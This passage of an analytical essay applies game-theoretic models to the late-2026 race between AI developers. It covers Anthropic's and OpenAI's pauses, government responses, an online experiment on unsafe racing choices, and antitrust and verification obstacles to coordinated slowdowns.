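|---|---|---|
| 10% | no reduction is enough | below 1.4% |
| 25% | below 9.6% | below 18% |
| 50% | below 40% | below 45% |

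A developer should therefore be more willing to delay alone if it thinks the danger is high or if it is ahead. Anthropic may meet either condition, so a lone delay doesn't show that its leaders are acting against the company's interests or that they expect rivals to follow.

Money may have played a part too. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The longer Chinese version, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slowdown suits AI companies because each more capable model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because a broker also recommended the shares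 that day and they joined an MSCI index. If racing is very expensive, models that treat it as free will exaggerate how much a company gives up by slowing down.

So far, the pauses have been a poor test of how rivals respond. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google was therefore not holding back products after OpenAI's September pause. That would fit a prisoner's dilemma, but Google had probably trained at least some of these models before the pause. It also had little reason to treat an emergency stop at OpenAI as lasting restraint.

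Rivals had even less chance to respond to Anthropic's delay, which was already under way when Amodei disclosed it. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Standard and UA.News report that OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones, but neither reports a matching delay. Now that Anthropic's delay is public, a better test would be whether any rival postpones its next training run or brings it forward to take advantage.

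### Would Amodei want everyone to stop?

In his November essay, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which is a clue to his payoffs. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. The answer would distinguish deadlock, in which a developer prefers racing even to a pause that everyone joins, from the other possible games.

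In January, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, so he appears to have changed his mind. He now gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. The first reason would not apply if everybody stopped. The other two still would, and they amount to a high V and a low p, the conditions that produce deadlock.

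He may mean different things by "pause". His proposals would slow the race rather than halt it, since he wants companies to keep building but spend longer on safety.

### What governments have done

President Trump responded sceptically to the calls for a slowdown, according to UA.News. His response is weak evidence of which game states are playing, because a government would refuse to slow down alone in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a stag hunt where it didn't trust China. It might also refuse because it thinks the danger is small or expects economic growth to win votes.

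The White House has nevertheless taken some steps towards assurance. It drew up a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, supports embedded evaluators and similar measures across the industry. It also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. States would want to avoid misunderstandings in every game, not only in a stag hunt, where an accident that looked like an attack could destroy the players' trust in each other. A hotline also doesn't limit what either side builds.

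Amodei advises the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. In the frontrunner model, a bigger American lead would make it easier for the United States to be careful, but would also give China more reason to gamble or to reject an agreement that froze its position. China might therefore see the controls as evidence that the United States wants to win, even if American officials see them as a way to gain time for safety.

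### Paid players in a laboratory race

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

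The researchers had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players reacted to each other, and that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

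The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being behind made an unsafe choice more likely, but the result was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Nobody had predicted these patterns, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

The payoffs help to explain why a higher risk had so little effect. The next table gives each player's expected score if both had to keep to one strategy for the whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average. (These scores are calculated from the rules and are not in the paper.)

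| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The first row is deadlock and the other two are stag hunts, but players could choose again each round. Against an opponent who always played safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win the prize in a nine-round race, with only a 7% risk of losing everything in the 60% group and a 10% risk in the 90% group. A single unsafe choice was therefore tempting even where all-out racing was a bad strategy. An opponent who copied that choice in the next round would cancel the lead, so copying could protect players as well as spread unsafe choices.

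These players' choices are weak evidence of how chief executives or presidents would behave. They had small sums at stake, and each endangered only themselves, whereas most of the models discussed here depend on a catastrophe that everyone shares. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. It does suggest that people watch their rivals more closely than the stated level of risk. If developers do the same, visible restraint by one of them might influence the others more than a new estimate of p would.

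### What happens inside and between the players

Abraham and colleagues assume that companies follow their government's lead, but in late 2026 the heads of American companies were asking for limits while the president doubted the need for them. Some of the companies' delays were also imposed on them, as with the export controls. A model of this situation would need at least two connected games, one between companies and one between states, with each government able to change its own companies' payoffs.

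The standard models of races between companies omit antitrust law. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking it, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. Companies in a stag hunt might trust one another completely and still fail to coordinate because their lawyers advised against it. This gives them a reason to ask for legislation even if they don't need anyone to punish cheating.

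A state also contains groups with different payoffs, so it doesn't act as a single player. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagrees that the industry should slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors, while the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks companies find it harder to bend regulation in their favor when the public is paying this much attention. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. China therefore has to judge both whether the current American government means its promises and whether a later one would keep them.

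Most of the game-theoretic models offer a choice between racing and restraint, but real pauses are partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones, with an exception for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and that he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

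The more useful a company's newest model is, the more such a wait slows the company. Suppose, for illustration, that the model lets researchers work 20% faster than its predecessor did. The company then loses about two days of progress in a 14-day wait and 15 in a 90-day wait. If the model doubles their speed, the losses are seven days and 45. The same rule would thus grow from a small concession today into a large one later, when companies would also be more tempted to break it.

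Partial restraint is also harder for a rival to recognise. OpenAI proposes to track models' intelligence by how accurately they predict text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this measure differently, according to UA.News. A company that stayed below an agreed limit by its own calculation could therefore appear to its rivals to have exceeded it.
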